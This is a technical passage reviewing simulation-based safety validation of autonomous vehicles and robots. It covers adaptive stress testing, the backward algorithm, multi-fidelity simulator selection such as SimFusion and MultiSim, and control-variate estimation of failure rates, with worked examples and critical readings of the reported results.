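The method builds on adaptive stress testing, in which a second learning program, the adversary, controls the environment of the system under test. At each time step the adversary chooses the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or the error in a sensor reading. The simulator then advances one step and returns a reward, and the adversary uses reinforcement learning to find which disturbances lead to high rewards. With ten updates per second and four disturbance values per update, a five-second scenario consists of 200 numbers, far more than the six or nine parameters in Shahrooei and colleagues' tests of Bayesian optimisation.

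The adversary looks for the most likely failure, whereas ordinary falsification looks for the lowest robustness value. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) justifies this choice on the grounds that in many settings a failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid the crash. An engineer learns more from a collision that ordinary behaviour could cause.

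If xₜ is the disturbance at time t and sₜ the state of the simulation, the task is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, not a product of probabilities. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger product always has a larger logarithm. Lee and colleagues therefore use this reward:

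- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end
- a constant R, zero or positive, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing

All runs that end in failure get the same constant, so the one with the highest total is the most likely. For example, suppose each disturbance x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a collision occurs if the disturbances over five steps add up to 4. The log-probability of each disturbance is −x²/2, apart from a term that doesn't affect the comparison. A single disturbance of 4 scores −8, while five disturbances of 0.8 score −1.6 in total. The five small disturbances are therefore e^6.4, or about 600, times as likely, and the adversary learns to prefer them.

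The penalty for missing has to be large enough that a miss scores worse than a collision. In this example, an adversary that does nothing scores 0 at every step. If the car then misses the pedestrian by 1 m and R is zero, the total is −1, which is higher than the −1.6 for the collision, so the adversary would learn to do nothing. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids this in a crosswalk problem with a penalty of 100,000 for any run without a collision, plus 10,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. The distance term also helps early in training, because it ranks unsuccessful runs by how close they came to a collision.

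Their crosswalk reward doesn't rank failures exactly by likelihood, though, because it penalizes the adversary by the Mahalanobis distance instead of the log-probability. This distance measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the average. In the example above, the penalty is 4 for the lurch and 5 × 0.8 = 4 for the five nudges, even though one collision is 600 times as likely as the other. Using half the squared distance would restore the ranking.

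If the search succeeds, it finds the single most likely failure in the simulator. Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a failure that is only the most likely among similar ones, and that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. A wrong model of how often pedestrians hesitate would change which failure counts as the most likely.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and reported the near collisions they found to its developers. The software was a compiled program with hidden internal state, so the adversary chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same run, which let the search return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds from the start.

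*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to software that helps ships avoid collisions. In earlier work of this kind, the adversary set another ship's accelerations at short, fixed intervals, and the ship could end up steering continuously at its target, which real ships rarely do. Sitorus and colleagues' adversary instead controls several ships by choosing their waypoints. A ship gets a new waypoint only when it has reached the previous one, and each waypoint must bring it closer to its destination. The trained adversary could also work against a different version of the collision-avoidance software, so a team may not have to train a new one from scratch after every release.

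### The backward algorithm

Training an adversary from scratch takes many simulations because the adversary has little to learn from until it happens to cause a failure. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) studies the same difficulty in games. One of its test problems is a walk along a cliff with N positions. At each position, one of two actions leads forward and the other leads over the edge, and the only reward is at the far end. A learner that starts at the beginning needs on the order of 2^N random steps to reach the reward for the first time, which is about a million steps for N = 20.

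The backward algorithm uses one recorded success to start the learner at the second-to-last position, where a single correct action earns the reward. Once the learner has learned that action, it starts one position earlier, and so on. The total number of steps then grows roughly with N², which is 400 for N = 20.

The recorded success doesn't have to be very good, because training can improve on it. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen moved the starting point back whenever at least 20% of attempts did about as well as the recording. The recording scored 71,500, and the trained program reached 74,500, partly by using a feature of the game that the researchers hadn't known about. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) applies the same idea within a single simulator, where a tree search first finds a failure and the backward algorithm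 then trains an adversary that may improve on it.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer take the recording from a coarse simulator and do the training in a detailed one:

1. Run adaptive stress testing in the coarse simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Replay the disturbances from that failure in the detailed simulator. If the coarse time step is 0.5 seconds and the detailed one 0.1 seconds, each coarse disturbance has to cover five detailed steps.
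3. Start the detailed simulator near the end of the replay and train the adversary to cause a failure from there.
4. Move the start earlier and train again, until the adversary can cause a failure from the beginning of the scenario.
5. If repeated attempts do not reproduce the failure, reject it as a false alarm and try another one.

In the example at the start of this section, training from 0.9 seconds into the run can't succeed, because the front of the car has already passed the pedestrian. Training from 0.3 seconds can succeed, but the pedestrian has to cover the remaining distance 2.1 times as fast as in the coarse run. If training starts from the beginning of the run, the pedestrian only has to walk 1.6 times as fast. An earlier start gives the adversary more time to spread out a change, so the failure it finds is usually a more likely one.

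The example also shows why one unsuccessful attempt to adapt a failure is a poor reason to reject it. More attempts confirm more real failures, but they also use more detailed simulation on false alarms. A tester has to limit the number of attempts without knowing whether the failure is real.

The detailed simulator must be able to start in the middle of a run. If it can't save and load its state, it can replay the disturbances from the beginning, as in the aircraft tests, but training from step 45 then requires simulating 45 detailed steps first. In a flaky simulator, the replay may also end in a different state each time. Salimans and Chen's program likewise rarely returned to the exact states in the recording, so it had to apply what it had learned to similar ones. This worked in the game Montezuma's Revenge but much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall.

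### Savings in the case studies

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer tested the method on several pairs of driving simulators, in which the coarse simulator was simplified in a different way each time. They compared how many detailed simulation steps the method needed with how many adaptive stress testing needed when it ran only in the detailed simulator.

When the simulators differed in their time step, the backward algorithm found a failure after 15,230 to 19,760 detailed steps, compared with 44,800 for the direct search. When they differed in perception, it took 6,330 detailed steps instead of 135,000. Starting from a coarse failure also reduced the number of detailed steps in case studies where the simulators differed in their equations of motion or in their tracker, which combines successive noisy measurements into a steady estimate of the pedestrian's position.

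The coarse search also takes computation. In the time-step case, the backward algorithm saved between 25,040 and 29,570 detailed steps, so it was worthwhile only if the whole coarse search took less computation than that. If a detailed step takes 100 times as much computation as a coarse one, the coarse search could run for 2.5 million steps before cancelling the saving. At a ratio of 1.8, as in Sorokin and colleagues' braking test, it could run for only about 45,000 to 53,000 steps, hardly more than the direct search needed in the detailed simulator. In the perception case, the algorithm saved 128,670 detailed steps, so the coarse search could run for about 230,000 steps even at a ratio of 1.8.

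Reinforcement learning results also vary between training runs, so the reduction of roughly 60% in the time-step case is less certain than the factor of 21 for perception. The large factor is plausible because a search that must find a failure through a perception system has more to discover by chance. Starting from a recorded failure removes much of that work, provided the failure carries over to the detailed simulator.

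As a proof of concept, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer also used DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator. The method found a failure after 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours, or almost nine seconds per step. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take four and a half days and 135,000 steps two weeks. With a simulator this slow, the coarse search adds little to the total time.

The driver under test in the case studies was a rule-based model, so the learned component was the adversary. The method treats the driver as a black box, so it can also be applied to a learned driver. In a cart-pole example from Koren and colleagues' 2020 paper, the system under test is a neural network, and the adversary pushes the cart. But the savings may not carry over to learned drivers. When the pedestrian's position changes slightly, a rule-based driver's braking mostly changes slightly too, which helps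 an adversary that adjusts a failure gradually. A camera-based network may detect the pedestrian in one simulator's images but not in the other's, so the nearest failure in the detailed simulator could be far from the coarse one.

### Passing knowledge in both directions

The backward algorithm passes information only from the coarse simulator to the detailed one, so if the detailed runs reveal an error in the coarse simulator, the next coarse search will repeat it. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) lets the adversary move between simulators in both directions and correct its model of the coarse one as it learns.

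Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. The adversary has to estimate these probabilities and rewards. Beard and Baheri's "knowledge MDP" adds the estimates to the problem, along with a count of how often the adversary has tried each action in each state. The count indicates how reliable each estimate is, and a state-action pair with fewer than a set number of samples is treated as unknown.

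The number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples is likely to be from the true value. Beard and Baheri allowed an error of 0.25 with a probability of 50%. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the standard form of the inequality gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.5) / (2 × 0.25²) = 11.1,

so 12 samples would be enough. "Known" is therefore a fairly weak label here.

The search begins in the coarse simulator and moves to the detailed one after ten steps in a row through known combinations. If it then meets at least five unknown combinations in a row, and the coarse simulator's model doesn't cover the current situation either, it can return to the coarse simulator and explore there with less computation. The program plans its next actions using the estimate for each combination from the most detailed simulator in which that combination is known. The coarse simulator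 stays the same, but the adversary stops relying on it where it has better information. At the end, the program checks every failure against the detailed simulator and rejects those that couldn't happen there.

The program also has a way to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. Once every step of a path is known, the program finds the step where the best action has the largest lead over the second best, and reduces the reward for that step by a fixed amount. After enough reductions, a different path scores higher.

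Beard and Baheri tested this on a four-by-four grid. The system under test moves towards a goal by always taking the nearest free step, and the adversary tries to block it or run into it. Some cells contain puddles, where a move succeeds only 20% of the time, and the coarse simulator doesn't represent their effect correctly. They ran 25 trials from random starting positions, with up to 1,000 iterations each.

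Early in the search, the method found up to six times as many failures per sample as the same kind of learner restricted to the detailed simulator. The advantage disappeared as both learners converged. This fits the theoretical worst case, in which the two-way method needs as many detailed samples as a one-way method. The largest reward reduction, 5 points, increased the number of failures by up to 15%, while small reductions made little difference.

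The test provides little evidence about what happens when two simulators disagree badly. The method uses coarse estimates in place of detailed ones only if the expected total rewards in the two simulators differ by less than a set tolerance. Beard and Baheri set the tolerance to 1,250, which probably never excluded any coarse estimates, because the reward for causing a failure was only 50 points and the penalty when the system reached its goal was 25.

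The grid is also small. With 16 cells for each of the two players, there are at most 256 combinations of positions, and the adversary can visit them all many times. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state, and counting visits works only if similar states are grouped. Beard and Baheri name this as a main limitation, along with a planning method that becomes slow on larger problems, and say the technique needs further development before it is a viable alternative.

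### Failures with no coarse counterpart

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that starting from coarse failures can hide failures that have no counterpart in the coarse simulator. The adversary may adapt a failure considerably, but it still starts from one found in the coarse simulator.

In the braking example with a stationary pedestrian and a car at 10 m/s, the adversary can still find the collision at 9 m that rerunning the coarse failures would miss. It starts from a coarse collision and gradually moves the pedestrian farther from the car, and every scenario along the way is a collision in the detailed simulator.

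Adaptation would have more trouble with the perception network that misses pedestrians only between 14 and 15 m. The car stops in time between 11.33 and 14 m, so the adversary would have to move away from a collision and cross almost 3 m of safe scenarios to reach the next one. Its reward discourages this, even if pedestrians are much more common at 14.5 m than at 11 m. A coarse simulator that supplies exact positions has no failures between 14 and 15 m, so a longer coarse search would not find a starting point there.

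The two-way method has a similar weakness because it moves up to the detailed simulator by following paths that looked promising in the coarse one. A failure rate calculated only from the regions such a search finds would be too low.

A team can reserve part of its detailed simulation for searches that don't start from a coarse failure, much as MFBO-Drive forces some runs at the highest update rate. A tester could search more directly for failures that the coarse simulator misses by adapting the differential version of adaptive stress testing in Lee and colleagues' paper on aircraft. That method runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary for a failure that occurs in the new system but not in the old one. The tester would instead run one controller in both simulators and reward failures that occur only in the detailed one, but this search would need the detailed simulator at every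 step.

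## Predicting when two simulators will agree

Adapting failures found in the coarse simulator tends to miss those that occur only in the detailed one. A tester could find more of these if a program predicted, before each run, whether the coarse simulator's result would be right. Sorokin and colleagues' SimFusion makes this prediction with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups. SimFusion runs a scenario in the coarse simulator if the classifier predicts that the two simulators will agree, and in the detailed one otherwise.

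In the braking example with a car at 10 m/s, the two simulators disagree only when the pedestrian is between 6.25 and 11.33 m away. If this band were known in advance, a search could run every other scenario in the coarse simulator without getting a wrong verdict.

### Learning from paired runs

The offline phase takes place once, before the search. The tester runs a set of scenarios in both simulators and labels each pair of runs "agree" or "disagree". The classifier learns from these examples to estimate the probability of agreement, given a scenario's parameters. In the emergency-braking test, the parameters are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. The most accurate classifier for this test finds the seven most similar scenarios among the paired runs and counts how many are labeled "agree".

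The tester then sets a confidence threshold, which was 0.8 in all of Sorokin and colleagues' tests. If the seven neighbours have equal votes, the two simulators must have agreed on at least six of them before a scenario goes to the coarse simulator.

Sorokin and colleagues used the Youden index to choose the threshold. They picked the one that maximized the share of agreeing scenarios the classifier accepts plus the share of disagreeing scenarios it rejects. This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, even though an unnecessary detailed run only wastes time and a wrongly trusted coarse run can hide a failure.

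A tester could set the threshold by cost instead. Suppose avoiding one wrong verdict is worth V seconds of computation, and a coarse run saves Δt seconds. If the probability of agreement is C, the coarse run is worthwhile when

(1 − C) V < Δt, or C > 1 − Δt / V.

A threshold of 0.8 therefore means treating a wrong verdict as equivalent to losing five times the time a coarse run saves. In the emergency-braking test, a coarse run saves about 14 seconds, so a wrong verdict counts as a loss of just over a minute. In the highway test, a coarse run saves four minutes, so a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 20 minutes. A team that considers missed failures more serious than this should set the threshold higher.

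### Searching with both simulators

The online phase is an evolutionary search, which improves a group of scenarios over many rounds:

1. Generate 10 to 20 scenarios spread across the allowed parameter ranges.
2. Estimate the probability of agreement for each scenario.
3. Run the scenario in the coarse simulator if the probability is above the threshold, and in the detailed simulator otherwise.
4. Compute the verdict from that run, along with scores for how dangerous the scenario was, such as the smallest distance to another road user.
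5. Keep the most dangerous scenarios, mix the parameters of pairs of them, and change some values at random to create the next group.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

Afterwards, the tester reruns every coarse failure in the detailed simulator and counts only those that it confirms.

Step 5 compares coarse and detailed scores as if they came from the same simulator. In the braking example, the scenario with the pedestrian at 9 m has a margin of +2.75 m in the coarse simulator and −2.33 m in the detailed one. If the classifier wrongly sends this scenario to the coarse simulator, the search ranks it as safer than a scenario with a detailed margin of +1 m and will probably drop it. The linked Gaussian processes described earlier estimate the gap between the simulators and correct for it. SimFusion does not correct for it, so it depends more on choosing the right simulator each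 time.

### Predicting agreement or predicting the outcome

The usual alternative is a surrogate model that predicts the outcome itself. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand used such surrogates to test driving systems in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (2022). Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with the surrogate method described earlier, from *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023). That method accepts a prediction only if the whole error band around it gives the same verdict. The band extends one average error to each side, and negative scores are failures. With an average error of 2, a prediction of 8 has a band from 6 to 10 and counts as a pass. A prediction of −1 has a band from −3 to 1, so the program runs the scenario and retrains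 the surrogate on the result.

Both methods have a similar risk of error in borderline cases. If the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution, a prediction exactly one average error away from zero has a 21% chance of giving the wrong verdict. SimFusion's threshold allows a 20% chance.

Sorokin and colleagues argue that agreement is easier to learn than the outcome, because a surrogate has to imitate perception, planning, the vehicle and traffic all at once. The braking example doesn't support this. At 10 m/s, the detailed verdict changes once as the distance grows, at 11.33 m, but agreement changes twice, at 6.25 and 11.33 m. The surrogate's task may be harder mainly because it has to predict an accurate number, whereas the classifier only has to output yes or no. The study didn't include a classifier that predicts the detailed verdict directly, which would have been a closer comparison.

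SimFusion has one clear advantage over a surrogate. It simulates every scenario, even if only coarsely, so the search never relies on a predicted score.

### Three driving tests

The study covers two driving systems. Autoware Mini, which runs on a research car at the University of Tartu, was tested with a crossing pedestrian and a car cutting in. Its simulators were CARLA and the coarse one described earlier, which leaves out perception. FrenetiX, a motion planner used on a research van in Munich, was tested on a highway lane change. Its detailed simulator was BeamNG, which models how a vehicle's body deforms, and its coarse one was the two-dimensional CommonRoad.

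A run counted as a failure if the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian while moving or was less than half a second from colliding with the other car. On the highway, a run failed if the car came within 0.5 m of another vehicle or ended more than 2 m from the goal, so some highway failures may have been safe drives that ended in the wrong place.

Both simulators must run the same scenario, or the classifier will learn differences in set-up instead of fidelity. For FrenetiX, the team used *MultiDrive* (2025), a framework that transfers scenarios between coarse and detailed driving simulators and compares the trajectories. For Autoware Mini, they compared trajectories in a pilot study.

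Sorokin and colleagues collected 592 paired runs. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but both showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. When the detailed simulator showed a failure, the other usually did not. The paper reports that most disagreements were these missed failures. If so, predicting disagreement is nearly the same task as predicting failure in the detailed simulator. However, other figures in the paper imply that false alarms were more common, so it is uncertain which kind of disagreement predominated.

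They then ran each method six times on each test, for between 2.5 and 6 hours. The table gives averages per search.

| | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failures, coarse simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Confirmed failures, detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Confirmed failures, surrogate | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| Confirmed failures, SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |
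| Scenarios tested, detailed simulator only | 360 | 320 | 70 |
| Scenarios tested, SimFusion | 410 | 305 | 118 |
| Share of SimFusion's runs that were detailed | 59% | 72% | 46% |

Averaged over the three tests, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed-only search and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. The ratio to the detailed-only search ranged from 1.4 in the cut-in test to 3.2 in the braking test. SimFusion also made 31% fewer detailed runs during the search, 3,085 instead of 4,500. The reported search times leave out the reruns that confirmed coarse failures.

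Although the two simulators agreed on most of the paired runs, SimFusion sent 62% of its scenarios to the detailed simulator. This is expected, because the search moves towards dangerous scenarios, where the simulators agree less. A team that uses the agreement rate in ordinary scenarios to estimate its savings will therefore overestimate them.

Many of the extra failures may be similar. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all methods by features such as speed and closest distance. In the braking test, SimFusion found failures in 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed-only search. But its failures were spread much less evenly across the groups, with an evenness score of 43% against 80%. Its coverage was wide partly because it found so many failures, which helped to define the groups. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), which looks back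 at four earlier surrogate methods, concludes that the field needs better metrics for evaluating such methods.

### How much the classifier contributes

To check whether the classifier caused the gains, Sorokin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. Both differences were statistically significant but small compared with SimFusion's lead over the detailed-only search.

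For FrenetiX, SimFusion found 44 failures per search, 22% more than random choice, which therefore found about 36. The detailed-only search found 16, so mixing the simulators at random achieved about 70% of SimFusion's gain over it. If the 17% advantage also holds for the braking test alone, random choice found about 211 failures there, compared with 76 for the detailed-only search.

The time saved by coarse runs may explain this for FrenetiX. With ten scenarios per round, the detailed-only search had time for only seven rounds, while SimFusion completed nearly twelve. An evolutionary search improves from round to round, so the last few rounds can produce many of the failures. The time saved explains very little in the other two tests, because SimFusion tested only 14% more scenarios than the detailed-only search in the braking test and 5% fewer in the cut-in test.

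Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each simulator gives the search different information about where the dangerous scenarios are. A result from the coarse simulator might then move the search out of an area where it would otherwise get stuck. This could also explain why random choice did so well, but they didn't test this. The random version had no classifier, so knowledge from the paired runs can't explain its performance.

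In the braking test, SimFusion's six searches produced 1,481 confirmed failures from 1,447 detailed runs, so at least 34 failures came from coarse runs. Unless the coarse simulator found many more than that, nearly every detailed run must have ended in a failure, compared with about one in five in the detailed-only search. SimFusion seems to have found a dangerous region and stayed there, which would also fit the uneven spread of its failures.

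The classifier's F1 scores of 0.87 for braking, 0.86 for the cut-in and 0.75 for the highway are weak evidence that it learned much. If these scores measure how well it recognises agreement, and the test data had the agreement rates given above, a rule that always predicts agreement would score 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX. F1 isn't an ideal measure here, though, because the search only uses the classifier to pick out scenarios where agreement is very likely.

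Even among those scenarios, the classifier made mistakes. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the coarse simulator, and in the detailed one 20% failed in the braking test and 16% on the highway. The classifier accepted a scenario only if it put the chance of disagreement at 20% or less, so if its probabilities were accurate, the disagreement rate across all accepted scenarios would be clearly below 20%. It was therefore probably overconfident in the braking test, although the paper gives no sample sizes.

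SimFusion made about 168 coarse runs per braking search and 64 per highway search. If nearly all of them passed, it missed about 34 failures per braking search and 10 per highway search. That is tolerable when the aim is to find many failures quickly. But the scenarios that passed aren't necessarily safe, and they would give an unreliable estimate of how often the car fails.

### The cost of paired runs

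Collecting the paired runs for the braking test took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as each three-hour search that followed. Excluding collection time, SimFusion found a confirmed failure every 44 seconds. Spreading that time over all six searches raises the interval to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate, including its training.

SimFusion's time per failure depends on how often the team reuses the classifier. For a single search, the paired runs add 108 seconds per failure, bringing the total to 152 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the detailed-only search, which needed no preparation. With two searches, SimFusion's total falls to 98 seconds per failure, well below that of the detailed-only search.

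In the study, all six searches tested the same software in the same kind of scenario. A new version of the controller may fail in different places, which would change where the simulators agree. The team would then need new paired runs to check the classifier, and possibly enough to retrain it. The detailed simulation in each pair can also reveal failures.

### Filtering out failures that only one simulator shows

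SimFusion needs a detailed simulator that the tester trusts as the reference. Many teams have only several general-purpose simulators and no good reason to trust one more than another. The digital siblings method from *Two is Better Than One* is meant for this situation and treats the simulators as equals.

The program searches for difficult roads separately in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, then runs each simulator's roads in the other. It groups the roads by their number of turns and sharpest curve. For each group, it multiplies the two failure rates. If the car always fails in Udacity and never in BeamNG, the product is zero, and the program treats the failures as a quirk of Udacity. The product is useful for ranking groups but is not a realistic failure rate, since it is only 25% when the car fails half the time in both simulators.

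The researchers compared these products with failure rates in a third simulator, a digital copy of a small physical car. They tested three lane-keeping networks, each trained once on ordinary simulator images and once on images altered to look like photographs. In four of the six cases, the combined result correlated better with the third simulator than either simulator alone did. For one network the correlation was 0.71, against 0.65 and 0.58 for the single simulators. In another case the combination did worse than both, at 0.45 against 0.47 and 0.52. Combining the simulators generally protected testers from relying on the worse one, but it didn't always beat the better one.

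Because the two searches run separately, each can spend hours on failures that don't occur in the other simulator. MultiSim, the method in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, runs every scenario in both simulators during the search and favours those with similar results. The researchers then checked a selection of the failures in a third simulator. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures also occurred there, compared with 65% for digital siblings. For searches in one simulator, 47% of failures occurred in both of the others, which is a stricter test. The best pair of simulators depended on the network. BeamNG and Donkey reached 98 to 99% for two of the networks but only about 26% for the third. BeamNG and Udacity reached 80% for that network.

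MultiSim also has an optional classifier that predicts disagreement, and it gives clearer evidence than SimFusion's that agreement is predictable. The training data contained almost equal numbers of agreements and disagreements, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would have an F1 score of at most about 0.67. MultiSim's classifier scored between 0.74 and 0.83. All three controllers were neural networks that steer from camera images, whereas FrenetiX is a conventional planner. However, the task was simple, with empty roads described by ten numbers, and some of the training data came from searches for disagreements. Most of the predicted disagreements lay between the roads on which the car passed and those on which it failed, like the band between the two stopping distances in the braking example.

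MultiSim discards a scenario without running it if the predicted probability of disagreement is above 0.7. This raised the number of confirmed failures per search from 23.0 to 25.3 for one network, from 15.5 to 15.8 for another, and from 4.1 to 8.3 for the third. Only the last increase is large, and it comes from six searches with widely varying results.

Discarding scenarios where the simulators may disagree makes sense when neither is reliable enough to show which result is right, but it would be a mistake when the detailed simulator is trusted. In the braking example, discarding everything a perfect disagreement classifier flags would remove every scenario between 6.25 and 11.33 m, where 80% of the detailed simulator's collisions occur.

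## Estimating average performance from many cheap runs and few expensive ones

The searches described so far look for dangerous scenarios, so the controller fails much more often in them than it does in use. To estimate its actual failure rate, or any other average, a tester picks scenarios at random in the proportions expected in use and averages the results. Halving the error of this average takes four times as many runs. When every run needs a real car or robot, testers may be tempted to add simulated runs to reach the number they need.

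### Why pooling the results gives a biased average

Suppose a warehouse robot tries to pick up 100 randomly chosen objects and succeeds with 64. In 900 more attempts, simulated with objects chosen the same way, it succeeds with 648, or 72%. Pooling the real and simulated attempts gives 712 successes in 1,000, or 71.2%, with a standard error of only 1.4 percentage points.

This estimate looks precise, but 90% of the attempts came from the simulator, so it contains 90% of the simulator's bias. With n real and k simulated runs,

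bias of the pooled average = (k / (n + k)) × (true simulated average − true real average).

Adding more simulated runs narrows the error bar and moves it closer to the simulator's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Paired runs measure the bias. The team also simulates the 100 attempts that the real robot made:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 60 | 4 | 64 |
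| Real failure | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

On the same objects, the simulated robot succeeds 76 times and the real one 64 times, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 12 percentage points. Subtracting 12 points from the 72% success rate in the extra simulated runs gives an estimate of 60% for the real robot.

The same calculation can start from the real robot's 64%. The simulated robot succeeded with 76% of the 100 paired objects but 72% of the others, which suggests the paired objects were slightly easier than average. Subtracting those 4 points from 64% also gives 60%. But the simulated and real results differ for 20 of the 100 objects, so the simulator only roughly predicts which objects are easy, and subtracting the full 4 points is probably too much.

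### The control-variate estimator

A control variate is a quantity that correlates with the one of interest and whose average is easier to find. Here it is the simulated result G, and the quantity of interest is the real result F. The estimator is

estimate = F̄ − β (Ḡ_paired − Ḡ_extra),

where a bar means an average and β sets how much of the correction to apply. The two averages of G have the same expected value, because both come from randomly chosen scenarios. Their difference is therefore zero on average, and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β, however bad the simulator is.

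A good choice of β reduces the variance. If the extra runs are independent of the pairs, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] + (1/k) β² Var(G).

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = (k / (k + n)) × Cov(F, G) / Var(G),

and putting this back into the variance gives

(1/n) (1 − (k / (k + n)) ρ²) Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the formula in this form for testing robots and cars.

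In the warehouse example, ρ is 0.55 and β is 0.56. The estimate becomes 64 − 0.56 × 4 = 61.8%, and the standard error falls from 4.8 to 4.1 points. The 100 paired runs then give the same precision as about 138 real runs without simulation. Subtracting the full 4 points (β = 1) would give a standard error of 4.6 points, equivalent to only 111 real runs.

### How much the correlation allows

Writing m = n + k for the total number of simulated runs turns the variance into

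[(1 − ρ²) / n + ρ² / m] Var(F).

Extra simulated runs reduce only the part of the variance that the simulator can predict. The remaining share is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results, and only more real runs reduce it. Even with unlimited simulated runs, a tester needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many real runs as without simulation to reach the same precision.

Cheap runs also cost something. If an expensive run costs c_F and a cheap one c_G, the best plan makes

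m / n = (ρ / √(1 − ρ²)) × √(c_F / c_G)

simulated runs for every expensive one. Even this plan beats spending the whole budget on expensive runs only if

ρ > 2√(c_F c_G) / (c_F + c_G).

| Correlation ρ | Expensive runs needed with unlimited cheap runs | Minimum cost ratio c_F / c_G for a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 1.3 |

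A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the number of expensive runs about fivefold, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by a quarter. The cost ratio hardly matters when the expensive run is physical, since the track runs by Fremont and colleagues took about two and a half person-hours each. It matters a lot when both runs are simulated. Coarse runs would be worth adding only if the correlation exceeded 0.96 at the cost ratio of 1.8 in Sorokin and colleagues' braking test, or 0.8 at the ratio of 4 in their highway test.

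### Sim2Val on three tasks

Luo and colleagues tested the estimator on real driving, using a neural reconstruction simulator to replay recorded drives. Each simulation repeated two seconds of the recording, then let the driving software control the car for eight seconds. For intersections, they had 138 paired runs and 781 additional simulated runs. The correlation was above 0.9 for both measures, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane centre.

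The variance of the estimated average fell by between 69.5% and 82.9%. The largest reduction was for distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, where 17.1% of the variance remained, so 138 paired runs plus 781 extra simulated runs gave the same variance as 138 / 0.171 = 807 real runs. Even a perfect simulator could reduce the variance by at most 85% with 781 extra runs, so the number of simulated runs was the main limit here.

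These measures favoured the simulator because the distance to the nearest vehicle depends largely on how busy the road is, and a reconstruction copies the traffic from the recording. The results don't show that the simulator would predict collisions or emergency braking equally well.

The second task tested a simple rule-based driver, using simulation at both fidelity levels. Traffic followed fixed paths in the low-fidelity runs and reacted in the high-fidelity runs. For scenes near long vehicles, the correlation between the two levels was 0.79 for one measure of path error, and 350 paired runs gave the same precision as 715 high-fidelity runs alone.

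The third task used a four-legged robot that had learned to walk in simulation. The team commanded a velocity, let the robot walk for two seconds, and measured how far its actual velocity was from the command. They did 200 paired runs and 400 extra simulated ones. The correlation between paired results was only 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%. A simulator can evidently be good enough to train a working controller but nearly useless for predicting which runs will go well.

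### Learning a better predictor

A coarse simulator can be informative even when its results correlate weakly with the detailed one's. In the braking example with a car at 10 m/s, the coarse margin is always 5.08 m larger than the detailed one, so the two margins have a correlation of 1. But if the tester wants the collision rate and compares verdicts, the correlation is only 0.38 for the earlier spread of distances, from 5 to 25 m, because the coarse simulator misses most of the collisions. Even unlimited coarse runs would then save only 14% of the detailed ones.

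Predicting the detailed verdict from the coarse margin solves this problem. The stricter pass mark from earlier, a coarse margin of at least 5.08 m, corrects every verdict at this speed, which raises the correlation to 1. Luo and colleagues learn such rules from data by training a small neural network, which they call a metric correlator function, on some of the paired runs. The network predicts the real result from the simulated result and features of the scenario, and its prediction replaces G in the estimator.

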